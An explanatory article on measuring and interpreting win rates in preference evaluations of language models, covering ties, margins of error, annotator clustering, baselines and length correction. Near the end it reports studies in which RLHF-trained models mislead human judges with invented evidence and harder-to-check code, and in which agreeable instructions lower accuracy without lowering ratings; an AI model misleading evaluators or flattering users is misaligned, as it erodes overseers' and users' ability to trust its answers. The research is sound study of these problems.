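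Ouyang and colleagues were also cautious about averages and suggested giving extra weight to a minority group's preferences when a text mainly affects that group. Neither an average win rate nor a table of results by group can determine how much extra weight is fair, but the table shows which groups would gain or lose.

A weighted average across groups is enough if the developer is choosing between two versions of a general chatbot and no large group clearly prefers the version that loses overall. Results by group are more useful if the developer can offer different models or settings to different users, or if a group that dislikes the new model has no good alternative. They are also more convincing if the developer chooses the groups before seeing any results and publishes the number of comparisons in each, since a surprising result from 100 comparisons may well be chance.

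## How is a win rate computed, and how precise is it?

A win rate counts each win as one, each tie as a half and each loss as zero, and takes the average:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons.

Suppose annotators make 1,000 comparisons between a new model and its baseline, and the new model wins 520, ties 200 and loses 280. Counting each tie as half a win, its win rate is (520 + 100) / 1,000, or 62%, and the baseline's is 38%. Two equally good models would each get about 50%.

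### What to do with ties

If the developer drops the ties, the new model has won 520 of 800 comparisons, or 65%. Dropping ties always moves a win rate further from 50% (unless it is exactly 50%), by an amount that depends on how common they are:

W − 50% = (1 − t) × (D − 50%).

Here W is the win rate with each tie counted as half a win, D is the win rate with ties excluded, and t is the share of comparisons that are ties. In the example, counting ties as half wins shrinks a lead of 15 points over 50% to 12. If 60% of the comparisons were ties, the same lead would shrink to 6, so readers can't compare two published win rates without knowing how each developer handled ties.

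*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares AI research agents by their scores on a set of tasks, uses a third convention and counts a tie as a win for neither side. The new model in the example would get 52% and the baseline 28%. Under this convention, a model can have a win rate below 50% and still win more often than its opponent.

*CoArena* (2026), which describes a system for comparing AI agents that operate computers, calls counting a tie as half a win for each side the standard approximation. The alternative is a statistical model with an extra parameter for how often ties occur, which makes sense when there are enough ties to estimate it. CoArena users can also mark both results as unacceptable. The system records this separately but scores it as a tie, since the user hasn't preferred either result. A win rate similarly doesn't show whether the two answers being compared were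 both excellent or both useless.

Ties also affect a model's score. In the public voting systems that *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) describes, a tie lowers the higher-rated model's rating and raises the lower-rated model's. Counting a tie as half a win has a similar effect on a win rate, pulling it towards 50%.

Ouyang and colleagues define the win rate as how often annotators preferred a model's answers to the baseline's. They dropped ties when they trained InstructGPT's reward model, but their definition of the win rate doesn't specify how they counted ties in the evaluation.

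### From a ranking to pairs

OpenAI's annotators ranked all the answers to a prompt, and a ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. If one of the answers comes from the baseline, K − 1 of these pairs compare it with another answer, and each counts as a win, tie or loss for that other answer.

Pairs taken from the same ranking aren't independent. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, then A is above C. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, but the eight comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28. Pairs also share answers, so a single terrible answer counts as eight losses for the model that gave it.

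Ouyang and colleagues ran into this problem in training. Pairs from the same ranking were "very correlated", and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one data set, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Each answer could appear in as many as eight pairs, so that pass could train the model on the same answer eight times. The researchers solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

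An evaluator should likewise treat a ranking as one observation. Three hundred rankings of nine answers contain 10,800 pairs, but they come from only 300 prompts. This overlap matters less for a win rate against a baseline if each model has one answer per ranking, because each ranking then adds only one comparison to a model's total. The models are still compared with the same baseline answer, though, so a bad baseline answer makes all of them more likely to win on that prompt.

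### InstructGPT's margins of error

Ouyang and colleagues used their largest SFT model, with 175 billion parameters, as the main baseline. The InstructGPT model of the same size had a win rate of 73.4 ± 2% against it. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with written instructions. The FLAN model had a win rate of 29.8 ± 2% and the T0 model 26.8 ± 2%. Annotators thus preferred the baseline to each of these two models in roughly 70% of the comparisons or more, depending on how ties are counted, although the researchers describe both models as slightly worse than the baseline.

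The margins are 95% confidence intervals. If a developer repeated an evaluation many times with new random samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true win rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language model tests from Anthropic, gives the usual formula:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the win rate and n is the number of independent comparisons. The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the result would typically vary between samples. To halve the interval, a developer needs four times as many comparisons.

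Solving the formula for the sample size gives n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/h², where h is the published margin of error. The table includes the direct comparison between InstructGPT and GPT-3.

| Comparison | Published win rate | Implied comparisons | Range allowed by rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT against SFT | 73.4 ± 2% | 1,900 | 1,200 to 3,300 |
| FLAN model against SFT | 29.8 ± 2% | 2,000 | 1,300 to 3,600 |
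| T0 model against SFT | 26.8 ± 2% | 1,900 | 1,200 to 3,300 |
| InstructGPT against GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% | 540 | 400 to 780 |

These counts are estimates from rounded figures. A published margin of 2 could be anything from 1.5 to 2.5, so the ranges are wide. The true counts would be higher if the researchers had already widened their intervals to account for related comparisons.

The formula is for comparisons that end in a win or a loss. Ties reduce the spread of the scores, so the correct interval is narrower. In the example with 200 ties, the formula gives 62 ± 3.0%, while the standard error of the actual scores (1, ½ and 0) gives 62 ± 2.7%. Miller notes that Meta's Llama 3 report used the win-or-loss formula for fractional scores on other tests, which tends to make intervals too wide.

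Without ties, the example's win rate is 65 ± 3.3%. With or without them, it is about nine standard errors above 50%, so how ties are handled changes the win rate but barely affects the strength of the evidence.

None of these intervals accounts for leakage, so a larger test with the same annotators may only narrow the interval around an inaccurate win rate.

### When one customer writes many prompts

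Thirty similar requests from one customer provide less information than 30 requests from different people. Statisticians call such a group a cluster and measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of comparisons per cluster and ρ is the within-cluster correlation. A correlation of 0 means that comparisons from the same customer are no more alike than any others, and a correlation of 1 means that they all have the same result. Dividing the number of comparisons by the design effect gives the number of independent comparisons they are worth.

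Suppose results for prompts from the same customer have a correlation of 0.3. With an overall win rate of 70%, individual customers' win rates would typically differ from the average by about 25 points. InstructGPT's test set had an average of 1.81 prompts per customer, so the design effect would be 1.2, and its 3,196 prompts would be equivalent to about 2,600 independent ones. The validation set for reinforcement learning had 31.55 per customer, so the design effect would be about 10, and its 16,185 prompts would be equivalent to only about 1,600. The test set would therefore give a more precise win rate, even though it is a fifth of the size.

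The formula assumes that all clusters are the same size, and uneven clusters make the design effect larger. If 1,700 customers sent one prompt each and another 70 sent 21 each, the average would still be about 1.8, but nearly half the prompts would come from the 70, and the design effect would be about 3.8. The average number of prompts per customer is therefore not enough to calculate the precision of InstructGPT's results.

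Miller shows that clustering can greatly increase the standard error. DROP is a reading test with many questions about each passage, and accounting for the shared passages tripled its standard error. MGSM has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Accounting for the shared problems raised its standard error by a factor of 1.88, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. These tests have right answers, so the correlation between one customer's prompts in a preference test could be quite different.

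*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found almost no effect from clustering by prompt in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on models' answers. Accounting for this clustering raised the estimated error by less than 0.1% for 99% of the model pairs. But few prompts appeared more than once, so nearly every cluster contained a single vote and the design effect had to be close to 1. The result doesn't rule out clustering by visitor, since one person may cast many votes on similar requests.

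If evaluators know who wrote each prompt, they don't need to guess the correlation. They can use a cluster bootstrap, in which they draw customers at random, allowing repeats, keep all the comparisons from each one drawn, and recalculate the win rate. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the win rate varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same approach for questions with several paraphrases, resampling whole questions instead of single paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. An interval reported as ± 2 points should then be between ± 3.3 and ± 5.

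### Why a few annotators can't give a precise answer

Each annotator's judgments also form a cluster. One person may like long answers and choose the new model 80% of the time, while another chooses it 60%. These clusters are often much larger than customer clusters. If forty people share 2,000 comparisons equally, each makes 50, and even a correlation of 0.05 between judgments by the same person gives a design effect of 3.45. With an overall win rate of 70%, that correlation means the rate at which each annotator chooses the new model typically differs from the average by about 10 points.

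Asking the same people for more comparisons soon adds little precision. However many comparisons J annotators make, they provide no more information than J/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same annotator. With five annotators and a correlation of 0.05, the limit is 100 independent comparisons. The table shows the margin of error around a 70% win rate at this correlation.

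| Annotators | With 2,000 comparisons | With 20,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ± 9.2 points | ± 9.0 points |
| 20 | ± 4.9 points | ± 4.5 points |
| 40 | ± 3.7 points | ± 3.2 points |
| 200 | ± 2.4 points | ± 1.5 points |

The margins for five annotators are optimistic, because five people are too few to estimate reliably how much annotators differ.

If forty annotators had each judged an equal share of about 1,900 InstructGPT comparisons and the correlation was 0.05, the published margin of ± 2 points would grow to about ± 3.6. InstructGPT would still be far ahead of the SFT model, but a three-point lead over another model would no longer be convincing.

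Most readers will need these wider margins, because they want to know what other annotators like the forty would prefer. A developer who only wants to know what those forty people prefer can ignore clustering by annotator, because the forty are then the whole population and not a sample from it.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated pairs of models, one slightly worse than the other, and compared two ways of resampling real ratings. One kept track of which person gave each rating, and the other treated ratings of different items as unrelated. The ratings came from 123 people who had all rated the same 350 conversations for safety. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the researchers ignored who gave each rating and 0.045 when they kept track. The p-value is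 the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the models are equally good.

The effect was larger for social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20. On four of eight measures, Pandita and colleagues needed 2,500 ratings instead of 500 to detect the difference. Toxicity ratings aren't preferences, and the worse model was artificial, so a preference test might need a smaller or larger increase in ratings. A developer can check for the problem only by keeping an identifier for each annotator, which published data sets often leave out.

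### One annotator per comparison or several?

OpenAI usually had one person judge each InstructGPT comparison. Asking three people would have reduced the error from individual judgments, but not the error from having a limited sample of prompts.

Miller separates these two errors for models that answer each question several times, and the same algebra works for annotators:

variance of the win rate = (V + S/K) / n.

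Here n is the number of prompts, K is the number of annotators per prompt, V measures how much the true win rate varies from prompt to prompt, and S measures how much annotators disagree on the same prompt. If there are no ties, S is half the disagreement rate. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, so S is about 0.137. With a win rate near 50%, V + S must be 0.25, so V is about 0.113.

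| Prompts | Annotators per prompt | Judgments | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ± 3.1 points |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | ± 2.5 points |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | ± 1.8 points |

With 1,000 prompts, even an unlimited number of annotators would only reduce the margin of error to about ± 2.1 points. Money is better spent on new prompts as long as they cost little compared with annotators' time. This calculation leaves out the limit that a small team of annotators puts on precision in both designs.

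Experiments support rating more items once each over rating fewer items several times, when the total number of ratings is the same. For *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues at Google had professional translators mark errors in machine translations of 181 documents, with three people checking every translation. They then simulated smaller studies by drawing from these ratings, and measured how often a second study put the systems in the same order wherever the first had found a significant difference. Studies with one rating per translation were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. *GENIE* (2021), which describes a system for standardising human evaluation, reports a similar result from 360 examples that three annotators judged on each of three days. Labelling three times as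 many examples once each gave less variable results than labelling each example three times.

One annotator per comparison is the better default for preference tests, because a win rate only requires a good average across all items. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found that even five to ten ratings per item are often too few, and that with a fixed budget, as many as 100 per item can give more reliable results than fewer ratings on more items. But they were mostly testing how well models predict people's ratings of each item, such as how offensive a tweet is, which requires a good estimate of what people think of that particular item.

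It is sometimes useful to have several people judge the same comparison. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this could have shown them where annotators disagree. A developer can find out by giving a random subset of comparisons to several people and the rest to one. Extra annotators also help when prompts are scarce, as with requests that only a specialist could write.

When several people judge the same comparison, the developer has to decide how to combine their judgments. *CoArena* uses their consensus and counts the comparison once, because counting every judgment would give it several times the weight of the others. But a majority vote exaggerates a lead. If each annotator has a 60% chance of preferring the new model on every prompt, the majority of three will prefer it about 65% of the time. Averaging the three judgments keeps the win rate at 60% and still counts each comparison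 once.

### Comparing two win rates

Suppose two versions of a model have win rates of 73.5 ± 2% and 71 ± 2% against the same baseline. To check whether the 2.5-point difference is significant, the evaluator compares it with its own margin of error, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. If the evaluator tested the versions on different prompts, that margin is √(2² + 2²), or ± 2.8 points, so the difference isn't significant.

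The margin is smaller if both versions answered the same prompts, because they tend to win and lose on the same ones. A bad baseline answer, for example, gives both of them an easy win. Miller recommends calculating the difference on each prompt first and then finding the standard error of those differences. If the correlation between the two sets of results is 0.5, the margin shrinks to

√(2² + 2² − 2 × 0.5 × 2 × 2) = ± 2.0 points,

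and the same lead becomes significant without a single extra judgment. A direct comparison between the two versions is paired in this way from the start.

Having the same person judge every model's answer to a prompt also helps, because a strict annotator is then strict with all of them. In Riley and colleagues' simulations for English to German, this roughly doubled the stability of the ranking compared with assigning translations to people at random. OpenAI's annotators did this whenever they ranked all the answers to a prompt.

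Comparing many models produces false alarms, just as testing many demographic groups does. Six models form 15 pairs, and 15 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 54% of the time. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's methods to any number of models and applies them to six models that answered the same 1,497 exam questions. Claims that one model beat another held up only when the analysis both paired the results by question and corrected for the number of comparisons.

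### Telling 52% from 50%

Lee gives the number of decisive comparisons, meaning those without a tie, that a developer needs to detect a small lead:

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²,

where δ is the distance from 50%. This gives the test a 90% chance of finding a real lead at the 5% significance level. For a true win rate of 52%, δ is 0.02 and n is about 6,600. With an 80% chance of finding the lead, the number is about 4,900. A win rate of 55% takes only about 1,050 comparisons, and 60% takes about 260.

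2,400 comparisons are too few to reliably detect a true win rate of 52%, even though they give a margin of ± 2 points. About half the time, the measured win rate will fall below 52%, the interval will include 50%, and the developer will miss a real improvement.

Lee examined 34 pairs of models that had at least 200 decisive votes each on Chatbot Arena. In six pairs, the leading model's win rate was within ten points of 50%, and a typical pair this close would need about 500 votes to detect a difference. A test that finds no significant difference between such models doesn't show that they are equally good.

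Lee also argues that carefully chosen prompts make differences easier to detect. Results varied less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench, a fixed set of test prompts, than on Chatbot Arena. But the median lead over 50% was also slightly smaller on MT-Bench (28.5 points, compared with 32.1), so the case for fixed prompts is weaker than Lee suggests. The medians are hard to compare, though, because the two sources did not cover the same model pairs.

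To plan a test, Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments. In one example, a win rate of 56% in a pilot of 50 implies that the full test needs about 730 judgments. But 56% from 50 judgments has a margin of about ± 14 points, so the true requirement could be under 100 or in the many thousands. It is safer to decide in advance on the smallest lead that would matter and calculate n from that, as Miller's version of the formula does.

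These numbers hold only if the comparisons are independent. If a fifth of the judgments are ties, getting 6,600 decisive comparisons takes about 8,200 in total, and a design effect of 1.2 from repeat customers raises that to about 10,000. If judgments by the same annotator have a correlation of 0.05, matching the precision of 6,600 independent comparisons takes at least 330 annotators, however many comparisons each makes.

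## What does a win rate against a baseline tell you?

InstructGPT's win rate was 85% against plain GPT-3, but only 71% when Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prefix of examples that helped it follow instructions. Both models were the same in the two comparisons, so the prefix accounts for the 14-point drop.

The 85% figure is useful to a customer who types a request and expects an answer, and the 71% figure is useful to one who already knows how to get good results from GPT-3. A developer can inflate a win rate by choosing a weaker baseline or prompting a strong one badly, so readers need to know which model the baseline was and how the evaluators prompted it.

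### Turning win rates into points

Win rates are easier to compare after converting them into differences in strength. The Bradley-Terry model does this with the formula that reward models use for single answers, applied to whole models. Evaluators often express the resulting strength scores in Elo points, which come from chess. On that scale, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−(R_A − R_B)/400),

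where R is a model's rating. Solving for the difference gives a lead of 400 × log₁₀(P / (1 − P)) points.

| Win rate | Odds of winning | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 70 |
| 71% | 2.4 to 1 | 156 |
| 85% | 5.7 to 1 | 301 |
| 97% | 32 to 1 | 604 |
| 98% | 49 to 1 | 676 |

InstructGPT therefore led plain GPT-3 by about 301 points and GPT-3 with the prefix by about 156. If the formula holds, the prefix added about 145 points, and GPT-3 with the prefix should beat plain GPT-3 about 70% of the time.

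### Why a middling baseline works best

For most of their comparisons, Ouyang and colleagues used the largest SFT model as the baseline because its performance was "near the middle of the pack". Because InstructGPT started as an SFT model, a win rate against this baseline also shows what the later training added.

A baseline that nearly always wins or loses is much less informative. A rise in win rate from 97% to 98% corresponds to about as many Elo points as a rise from 50% to 60%, but it is far harder to detect. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error on a model's lead is about ± 22 Elo points at a win rate of 50% and about ± 63 at 97%. At 100%, the Elo formula gives an infinite lead, so the evaluator learns only that the model is much better than the baseline.

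In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of baseline matters. They had a language model judge every pair of answers that 22 models gave to each of 750 prompts, and ranked the models from the results. They then used each model in turn as the only baseline and checked how well the resulting ranking matched the full one. With the best baseline, Gemma 3 27B, 5 of the 231 pairs of models were in the wrong order. With the worst, o3, 21 were, although o3 was the strongest model in the group. The weakest models were also poor baselines.

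o3 was a poor baseline because it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. When two models both lose to the baseline on a prompt, that prompt doesn't show which of them is better. With o3 as the baseline, a typical pair of models got different verdicts on only 45% of prompts, compared with 61% for the most informative baseline, o3 Mini. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that detecting a small difference between two models would take about 1,370 prompts with o3 and 1,010 with o3 Mini, both more than the benchmark contains.

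The recommendation to use a middling baseline applies only to ranking many models. A developer testing a new training method should compare it with the method it is meant to replace. With three models or fewer, comparing every pair directly takes no more work than comparing each model with a baseline. A baseline also needs replacing as models improve, because one that ranked in the middle of last year's models may lose to all of this year's.

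### Checking the formula on InstructGPT

A common baseline is attractive partly because it seems to make other comparisons unnecessary. Given InstructGPT's win rate against the SFT model and the SFT model's win rate against a third model, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts how often InstructGPT will beat the third. Ouyang and colleagues don't present a test of this prediction, but they published the figures needed for one, because they compared InstructGPT directly with versions of GPT-3 that they had fine-tuned on the T0 and FLAN collections.

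InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate against the SFT model gives it odds of 2.76 to 1. The T0 model won 26.8% of the time against the same baseline, so the SFT model beat it with odds of 2.73 to 1. Under the formula, these odds multiply, so InstructGPT should beat the T0 model with odds of about 7.5 to 1, or 88% of the time.

| Opponent | Opponent's win rate against SFT | InstructGPT's predicted win rate | Result of direct comparison |
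|---|---|---|---|
| T0 model | 26.8% | 88% | 79 ± 4% |
| FLAN model | 29.8% | 87% | 78 ± 4% |

Both predictions are about nine points too high. GPT-3 with the prefix appears to show the same pattern. Ouyang and colleagues place it below the SFT model, so InstructGPT should beat it more than 73.4% of the time. The direct result was 71 ± 4%, though that difference alone could be chance.

Chance probably doesn't explain the other two gaps. The predictions have margins of only about 1.5 points, so the combined margin for each gap is a little over 4. Even if clustering by annotator and customer doubled every margin, each gap would still be slightly larger than its combined margin.

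Ties could explain more, because counting each one as half a win shrinks large leads by more points than small ones. A 40% tie rate in every comparison would reproduce both direct results almost exactly. But InstructGPT can't have tied with plain GPT-3 more than 30% of the time, because a higher tie rate would keep its win rate below 85%.

Differences between prompts could have the same effect. Suppose that on half the prompts, such as simple questions, InstructGPT beats the SFT model 55% of the time and the SFT model beats the T0 model 55% of the time. On the other half, such as requests for stories, both figures are 92%. Each comparison then averages 73.5%, close to the published results. Applying the formula to each kind of prompt separately gives InstructGPT win rates of 60% and 99% against the T0 model, which average about 80%. So the formula can be right for each kind of prompt but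 off by eight or nine points when applied to the averages. These numbers are invented, but large differences between prompts are plausible here. Ouyang and colleagues point out that T0 and FLAN focus on tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification, while their customers mostly wanted open-ended writing.

### When no set of scores fits

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that Bradley-Terry scores describe a set of preferences exactly only when the odds of A beating B always equal the ratio of two positive numbers, one belonging to A and the other to B. The odds of A beating C must then equal the odds of A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating C, and InstructGPT's published results don't meet this condition.

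Evaluators can still fit scores to such data, and the software gives no warning. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the usual method then finds the closest approximation, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. The scores therefore depend partly on which comparisons evaluators chose to run. Ouyang and colleagues' margins of error imply that InstructGPT and the T0 model were each compared with the SFT model about 1,900 times, and with each other about 400 times. Scores fitted to all these comparisons put InstructGPT about 320 Elo points ahead of the T0 model. If the direct comparison had been as large as the other two, the lead would be about 280. The direct comparison alone implies a lead of 230.

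An evaluation with a single baseline can't reveal this problem. Each model has only one result, so some set of scores always fits perfectly. To detect the problem, at least some of the models also have to be compared directly with each other.

The most extreme failure is a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. This can happen even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each answer beats one of the others by two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin. All three would have equal Bradley-Terry scores, which predict a 50% win rate for every pair, but the actual rates are 67% and 33%.

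*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for such inconsistencies in GPT-4 Turbo's choices. GPT-4 Turbo gave contradictory preferences on about 4% of prompts when comparing three models that were far apart, and on about 8% when comparing three similar models. A bias towards answers in a particular position was part of the cause, but some contradictions remained on prompts where the order of the answers made no difference.

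The overall win rates had no cycles, but predictions based on them still had smaller errors. For example, GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. This would predict that GPT-4 Turbo also beats Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. The prediction was too low here and too high for InstructGPT, so evaluators can't correct the errors by shrinking every prediction.

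Small errors can change a ranking when models are close. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models using each in turn as the baseline, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank with every baseline. They recommend comparing every pair of models and then fitting Bradley-Terry scores, which brought their ranking slightly closer to one based on human votes. These experiments used models as judges, so human preferences may be more or less consistent.

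*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) uses plain win rates, which don't assume that preferences are consistent across pairs of models. But a plain win rate applies only to the two models compared. Someone choosing between InstructGPT and the FLAN model should therefore rely on the direct 78% win rate rather than on each model's results against a third.

### How disagreement shrinks a lead

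Win rates also depend on how reliably annotators recognise the better answer. Suppose one answer in each pair really is better and every annotator picks the wrong one at a constant rate e. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens at a rate of (1 − e)² + e². OpenAI's training annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, which would make e about 16%.

The observed win rate would then be

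observed = e + (1 − 2e) × true,

where "true" is the share of prompts on which the new model's answer is better. A model that is better on 80% of prompts would have a win rate of only 70%. Even a model that is better on every prompt would reach just 84%, because annotators would still make mistakes 16% of the time.

InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3 is slightly above this ceiling. The two figures are compatible within its margin of ± 3 points, but only if InstructGPT gave the better answer to practically every prompt. More likely, annotators make fewer mistakes when one answer is much better than the other, as when they choose between a story and a list of story assignments.

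Stiennon and colleagues' study of Reddit summaries supports this. They report that the least skilled annotators agreed with researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, while the most skilled agreed with them about 85% of the time on the easiest. This range doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty, because skill varies too, but the researchers also agreed with one another more often on easier comparisons.

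If annotators made errors at the same rate on every comparison, those errors would explain most of the gap in the InstructGPT check. Correcting the win rates against the SFT model for a 16% error rate, applying the Bradley-Terry formula, and putting the errors back gives predictions of about 81% against both the T0 and FLAN models, close to the direct results of 79% and 78%. But annotators probably make fewer errors on easy comparisons, in which case errors explain less of the gap and differences between prompts may explain more.

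Evaluators shouldn't routinely correct win rates in this way, because disagreement isn't always error. If 30% of readers want a shorter answer and the other 70% want a longer one, 70% is the right win rate for the longer answer. Some of the disagreement in the summary study does seem to have been error by the researchers' standards. When Stiennon and colleagues used the most common choice of three annotators instead of one annotator's choice, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%.

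### Longer answers and length-controlled win rates

A model may win because its answers are longer, which is a problem if the extra length doesn't help the reader. Stiennon and colleagues found that their largest RLHF model wrote longer summaries than people did. After the researchers adjusted for length, annotators preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones roughly 65% of the time, down about 5 points. Length also explained about a third of the model's advantage over a model of the same size without RLHF.

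One correction is for AlpacaEval, where a model judge compares each model with a fixed baseline. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, try to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fit a regression in which the log-odds of a win are the sum of three terms:

log-odds = model + φ × tanh(length difference / typical difference) + prompt.

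The first term is the new model's general advantage over the baseline. The second is the effect of length, where φ measures how strongly length influences the judge and tanh makes each extra word matter less as the difference in length grows. The third accounts for differences in how hard the prompts are for the baseline. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and calculate the win rate from the other two.

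For example, suppose the model term is 0.2, φ is 0.8, and the prompt term is zero. If the new model's answers are longer by one typical difference, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61. The total is 0.81, which gives a 69% win rate. Without the length term, the win rate is 55%, so most of the apparent lead came from length.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to be brief or detailed. GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate against its own ordinary answers, which served as the baseline, was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. The correction changed these to 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the win rates' correlation with a ranking based on public votes from 0.94 to 0.98, although this improvement falls just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.07).

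The correction has to be hard to exploit. A developer could cut answers short whenever the model was doing badly, so that the regression would attribute the losses to brevity and raise the corrected score. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues penalise large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first. Developers can still manipulate the score to some extent. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that the length-controlled win rate of one version of Llama 3 8B ranged from 23% to 29% depending only on the answer length requested in its instructions.

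A similar term could adjust for lists, headings or other features of style. But the regression can't show whether a feature makes an answer better. A longer recipe may win because it includes the oven temperature, and removing the effect of length would then remove part of a real improvement. Reporting the win rate both with and without the correction therefore makes sense. If a model leads before the correction but not after it, someone should read a sample of the longer answers to see what the extra words add.

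### Preferred but not more correct

Annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, and the answers were often more accurate too. Ouyang and colleagues found that on tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information roughly 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Annotators could check this because they had the text.

Other errors are easier to miss or forgive. In one of the researchers' hand-picked examples, someone asks why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 writes about tasting enlightenment, while InstructGPT politely summarises several theories and attributes one to "some experts". An annotator could reasonably prefer InstructGPT's answer, although neither answer corrects the false premise.

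In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether approval can rise without any improvement in correctness. They had people judge whether individual answers from models before and after RLHF were correct, rather than choose between two answers. The tasks were reading questions and programming problems with known solutions. The judges had three minutes to check an answer about a passage of around 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to check a program.

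After RLHF, judges accepted 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers as correct, depending on the experiment, while actual correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% on reading questions, with a reward model trained for the task, and from 30% to 48% on programming problems. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for its answers to reading questions, and its faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the few simple tests that the judges wrote.

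A later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), casts doubt on the reading experiment. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut the stories so short during training that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never saw the stories, so training could reward persuasive arguments but had no reliable way to reward correct ones. When they fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of stagnating. They had the resources to repeat only one of the three experiments, and they didn't repeat the part with human judges.

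In a reply included in the LessWrong forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues argue that cutting long texts is common in practice, and that real annotators often can't check long sources either. The point about annotators is fair, but if a model can't see the information it needs, we learn little from the experiment about ordinary RLHF, where the model usually can. The programming result is better evidence. The code cut short roughly a third of those problems too, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. The programming study is still small, with ten student judges and a result that was only just significant.

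More recent experiments show that people can also rate a model lower when it is told to prioritize accuracy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), about 400 people discussed policy or worked on emails with versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, it was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version, but participants found it less respectful and less satisfying. A version told to agree with users was right only 8.7% of the time in the same test, and participants rated it no worse than the ordinary one.

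The participants weren't asking the factual questions used in the accuracy test, so they had little chance to notice those errors. Annotators in a preference evaluation often have little chance to notice factual errors either. If correctness matters, a developer should measure it separately, with questions that have known answers or with experts who have enough time to check.

### Reading one win rate

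In 71 ± 4% of comparisons, the contractors who had supplied the training data, following OpenAI's evaluation guidelines, preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3 with the prefix. The prompts came from customers who were not represented in the training data. Even if the proper margin were twice as wide, the lower end would be 63%, so it is safe to conclude that these annotators favoured InstructGPT on prompts like these.

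InstructGPT's win rate would be 71% if everyone preferred it on the same 71% of prompts, or if 71% of people preferred it on every prompt, so the win rate alone doesn't show that 71% of customers would prefer it. In the first case, OpenAI should look for the kinds of request on which InstructGPT does worse. In the second, some customers want a different sort of answer, and better performance on particular tasks may not change their preference. Having several people judge the same prompts would help distinguish these cases.

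InstructGPT's answers may have been worse on fewer than the 29% of prompts where it lost, because annotators make mistakes. If they chose the wrong answer 16% of the time, InstructGPT's answers would really have been worse on about 19% of prompts. The win rate also doesn't measure how many of either model's answers were true.

The win rate may also depend on the prefix given to GPT-3, which came from a brief competition between two researchers. A prefix that a customer had spent weeks on might have made GPT-3 harder to beat. That customer would learn more from a small test with their own prompts and prefix than from this win rate.

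## Do live votes from the public solve the problem?

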